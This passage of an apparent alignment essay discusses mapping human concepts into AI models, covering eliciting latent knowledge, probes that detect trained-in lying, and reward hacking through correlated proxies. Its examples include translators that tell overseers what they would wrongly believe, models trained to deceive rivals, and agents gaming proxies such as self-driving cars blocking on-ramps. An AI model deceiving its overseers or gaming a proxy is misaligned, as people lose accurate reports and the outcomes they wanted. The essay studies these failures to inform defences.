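Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models on similarity judgements instead of category labels. They started with people's answers to odd-one-out questions about sets of three objects, and adjusted a large vision model, the "teacher", until its similarities approximately reproduced these answers. They then used the teacher to generate answers to a huge number of new questions about other pictures, and trained several "student" models to produce similar answers. This meant that a relatively small amount of human data could reshape much larger models.

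To see what had changed, they asked 473 people odd-one-out questions of three types. Coarse questions compared broadly different things, fine questions compared things within one category, and boundary questions tested where one category ends and another begins. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Question | Models before | Models after | People |
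|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Many of the models already handled category boundaries about as well as people do, but they were much worse at the broad relationships between categories. One model, for instance, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed them closer to other animals. Training also moved pictures from the same basic-level category closer together, and had a smaller effect of the same kind on pictures from the same superordinate category.

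We would expect some of the improvement on coarse questions, because each training question had two pictures from one broad cluster and one from another, which emphasised broad distinctions. But the models also improved at other tasks, such as learning a new category from a single picture, so they had learned more than how to answer this kind of question. *Nature* published the work in November 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

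These results are a reason not to focus only on the basic level. If a vision model already separates dogs from cats but groups lizards with plants, it lacks a distinction above that level. A translator for "animal suffering" would depend on the model treating lizards as animals, and telling one lizard from another wouldn't help.

Training with labels or similarity judgements could in principle extend to values, because people can judge stories as well as pictures. Anyone using labels would have to choose between a general one, such as "cruelty", and more specific ones, such as "bullying" and "torture". Peterson and colleagues' results might suggest starting with the specific labels and Ahn and colleagues' with the general one, but both studies were about pictures.

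Similarity judgements avoid the choice of level, but Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context or more complex relationships, and that people's concepts may vary between individuals and cultures. Fairness involves all of these. Suppose three families divide a cake. One gives everybody an equal slice, another gives the baker the biggest, and a third gives the biggest to whoever is hungriest. Someone who cares about equality might say the first family is the odd one out, while someone who objects to rewarding merit might pick the second. The training method combines many people's answers into probabilities, so it would probably treat this disagreement as uncertainty, even if everyone was sure of their answer.

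## What could go wrong if an AI's goals rested on basic-level concepts?

Suppose researchers have found a mapping for "child", "home" and many other everyday concepts, and programmers have used it to state an AI's goals. The AI predicts the results of many plans, a translator reads those predictions, and the AI carries out the plan that the translator rates best. The outcome could still be bad, even if every concept is at the right level.

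### A translator that imitates people

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a particular plan. The AI could choose plans whose predicted video looks good, but the video might look good because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow represent the theft. People would therefore like a translator that can read the predictor's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still in the room?"

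People can train the translator only on cases where they are sure what happened, and two different translators would fit those cases perfectly. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The two agree whenever people aren't fooled. If a plan removes the diamond and fools people into thinking it is still there, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

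Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,980, so training would favour the simulator.

Restricting the translator to basic-level concepts doesn't solve the problem, because "diamond" and "room" are already everyday words and both translators answer in them.

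Basic-level concepts might still help indirectly. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated translators, because a human simulator has to contain all of a human's reasoning, while a direct translator only needs to locate each concept. They found that this could fail if the AI's model were very unlike ours. An AI that modelled everything as particles and fields might need an extremely long definition of "person". If it had a feature close to the human concept, the definition would be short, and the penalty might favour direct translation.

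However, an AI trained on human writing probably has features for people's beliefs too, so imitating those beliefs would be just as short to specify. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that, in a language model's activity, the direction for what people in a past era believed is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. The paper warns that its "truth" direction may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. Even so, a search through the model's features could find the popular belief as easily as the fact.

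Other penalties have similar weaknesses. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding translators whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator could earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

### Cases where appearances mislead

A more direct remedy is to include cases where an observer would be wrong but the labeller knows the truth. For example, someone could hide the diamond and then label the video themselves.

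*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why such cases matter. In a simple game, a language model sees a secret number, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the number but tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover the number. In conversations with allies, the number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. On conversations with rivals, this probe scored 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it ranked nearly every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

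The model had therefore retained the correct information all along. But the second probe also had about twice as many examples, and finding a number written in the prompt is much easier than finding out whether a child is safe.

Christiano and colleagues expect the remedy to fail against a capable enough AI. A human simulator could learn to imitate an extremely careful person who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would match all the labels but miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

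Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people judging an AI's answers make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others, it may produce one that says whatever the judges would believe. If the judges make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will do this. The proof assumes that people and the AI share variables, so even a perfect match between their concepts wouldn't prevent the problem.

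The first of these results shows that training can go wrong, not that it usually does. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The errors were simple, such as raising the first digit of a sum by one, but the probes were often right when the models' answers were wrong.

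Models' answers also provide some encouraging evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from a large number of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability has over 90% of the predictive power of those inferred beliefs. This shows that the models are consistent, but a consistent imitation of human opinion could pass the same test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. That would require the model to extrapolate correctly beyond every evaluator it had encountered.

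### Can a narrow set of examples be enough?

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could safely find the right translator from easy cases alone. They start with two requirements that seem modest. The translator must never output "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly output "no". It must also output "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't have labelled.

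If a method always met both requirements, people could add the new cases to the labelled set and run the method again, perhaps with a predictor trained on different data. Each round would add at least one case, so as long as people could find suitable predictors, they could continue until they had covered every case. They would then have a translator that applied their words correctly to any situation.

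The researchers find this implausible. In one of their examples, a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs would work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond wouldn't bother its owner. "Dog" and "diamond" are both everyday concepts, so a translator couldn't tell from their level that mirroring matters for one and not the other. It would need to know what people value about dogs, which it could hardly learn from a narrow set of factual answers. The researchers argue that it would need the same knowledge to recognise when to stop extending a concept.

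Critics reply that the argument moves from questions with clear answers to questions without them. A translator could output "unclear" in the strange cases, and the AI could search for plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. The process might also stop at a limited set of cases that follow safely from the labelled ones.

The argument also depends heavily on the translator's "yes" labels always being correct. If each round had a 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of completing 100 rounds without an error would be 37%. A realistic method could therefore be useful for a few rounds without leading to a perfect translator. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved their conclusion. But the dog example still shows a danger, because the translator might label the mirrored dog "healthy" and nobody would know that it had applied the word too broadly.

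### A happy household with nobody in it

Suppose an AI's goal is to make households happy, and the translator recognises a happy household by ten features, such as warm rooms, laughter, toys on the floor and the smell of cooking. These features normally go together because the same people cause them. Basic-level categories also rely on such correlations, but a powerful AI could change the world so that the correlations no longer hold. It could use heaters, loudspeakers and a few other machines to give an empty house all ten features.

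*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this kind of failure precisely. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that correlates with the true goal in the situations that ordinary behaviour produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than ordinary behaviour would. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten everyone's journeys and the proxy was average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to a motorway, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars behind them stuck.

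In the household example, suppose half of all homes are happy and have eight of the ten features, while the other half have four. One home in a million is an empty house with all ten. The correlation between the number of features and happiness is still above 0.99999, but an AI that maximised the number of features would turn every home into an empty house with all ten.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to keep the AI close to familiar situations by maximising

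average proxy score − σ√(1 − *r*²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy in ordinary situations, and *r* is the proxy's correlation with the true goal. χ² measures how far the AI's plan departs from the usual mix of situations. To calculate it, we divide how common each situation is under the plan by how common it usually is, average these ratios over the situations the plan produces, and subtract 1.

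For the households, σ is 2 and σ√(1 − *r*²) is about 0.006. Emptying every home makes a one-in-a-million situation universal, so √χ² is about 1,000 and the penalty is 6 points. The average score rises only from 6 to 10, so the plan isn't worthwhile. Making every home happy in the ordinary way raises the average by 2 points with a penalty of just 0.006. (The plan that scores best of all would still empty about one home in 2,800.)

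Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy in several simulations. The table shows how well the AI did on the true goal in three of them. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
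| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three, although it helped only slightly in the pandemic simulation. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true result, and people couldn't measure that result if they didn't know how to specify the true goal.

The remedy also penalises plans for being unusual, whether or not they are bad. A new way of living that made families much happier would incur the same kind of penalty as the empty houses. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead have the AI prepare for the worst true goal that fits the known correlation. Their method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case. But the correlation gives no information about situations that never arise in ordinary behaviour. Those situations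 could be arbitrarily bad by the true goal, so this method must avoid them too.

Another reply is that the AI should ask people whenever features that normally occur together stop doing so. Suppose a detector tracks laughter and the carbon dioxide that people breathe out, which have a correlation of 0.95. A standard measure of unusualness that allows for correlations gives 1.0 when both are one standard deviation above average. It gives 6.3 when laughter is one standard deviation above average and carbon dioxide is one below, even though neither reading is unusual by itself. Mallen and colleagues applied this measure to the outputs of their probes. It distinguished the models' untruthful behaviour from their truthful behaviour with a score of 0.95 out of 1, although it had not been fitted to any untruthful examples.

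For this to work in the empty house, the detector must track something the AI hasn't faked. The ten listed features won't reveal the problem, because they are all present. The people it asks also need to know more than the cameras show, or they will approve the plan for the same reason a human simulator would.

We could add "people live there" as an eleventh requirement. The AI would then have a reason to look for the easiest thing to produce that the translator classifies as a person, and the boundary of "person" depends on people's values.

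### Concepts that people lack

An AI that keeps learning may also start to prefer a different level of description, as bird experts do, or form concepts that no human has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts unknown to humans in AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that represent concepts, and kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another AI could learn. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

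Four people is a small sample, but the result suggests that experts can learn some of a machine's concepts. It doesn't show how many others they could learn, because the researchers chose teachable concepts.

Human concepts may also become harder to find deeper inside a model. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50% to 65% in the deeper layers.

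Everyday concepts may be more stable than scientific ones. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that physics has changed enormously since ancient Greece, while our concept of a dog has hardly changed. It predicts that advanced AIs will form unfamiliar concepts in physics, mathematics and specialised fields, but suggests that there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. This is a good reason to start a mapping with basic-level concepts, but it is less reassuring about concepts like "fairness".

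A familiar concept could also disappear from the AI's model because the AI no longer needs it. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions about society without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. Such an AI might predict the average health of a city's children very accurately but have nothing in its model that corresponds to any particular child.

### Searching again after the model changes

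A supporter of the mapping claim can reply that the regularity is about *human* concepts. If the AI's model changes but people's concepts don't, researchers can search the new model for the same concepts. To do this, they would have to notice the change, stop the AI from acting on the old mapping while they searched, and keep labelled examples that included cases where appearances mislead. They would also need the AI not to interfere.

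A mapping from a human concept to a model's internal representation may still work after small changes to the model, without a new search. *Social Priors* (2026) found a direction for truth in one language model and applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions, where it still distinguished true statements from false ones, scoring between 0.94 and 1.00. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a base model into a chatbot moves its representation of sycophantic lying, or telling users what they want to hear, away from other kinds of untruth. A probe that transferred well between them in the base model transferred less well in the chatbot. People would therefore have to recheck a mapping on many kinds of cases, because it could fail on one kind while still working on most.

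A new search can even replace a good translator with a bad one. Jayabahu gave one model a series of instructions and trained a new probe for each, using only conversations with allies. On the rival conversations, these probes scored anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe that was never retrained always scored at least 0.875. For one set of instructions, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986, although both had been perfect on new ally conversations. Keeping the old translator and comparing it with the new one would be safer, especially on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

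Researchers might ask a second AI to describe any unfamiliar concepts they found in the first. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such descriptions often reflect the second AI's knowledge of the world more than the first AI's. The descriptions would be least reliable for concepts that only the first AI had.

People's own concepts can change as well. Suppose a woman justifies almost everything she does by saying it makes her ancestors happy, and then stops believing they still exist in any form. She might give up the values that depended on them, keep those values without that justification, or start to treat "making my ancestors happy" as a figure of speech. A new search could find the concept "ancestor" in the AI's model, but it couldn't determine which of these she would choose. Someone would have to ask her, and she might need time to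 decide.
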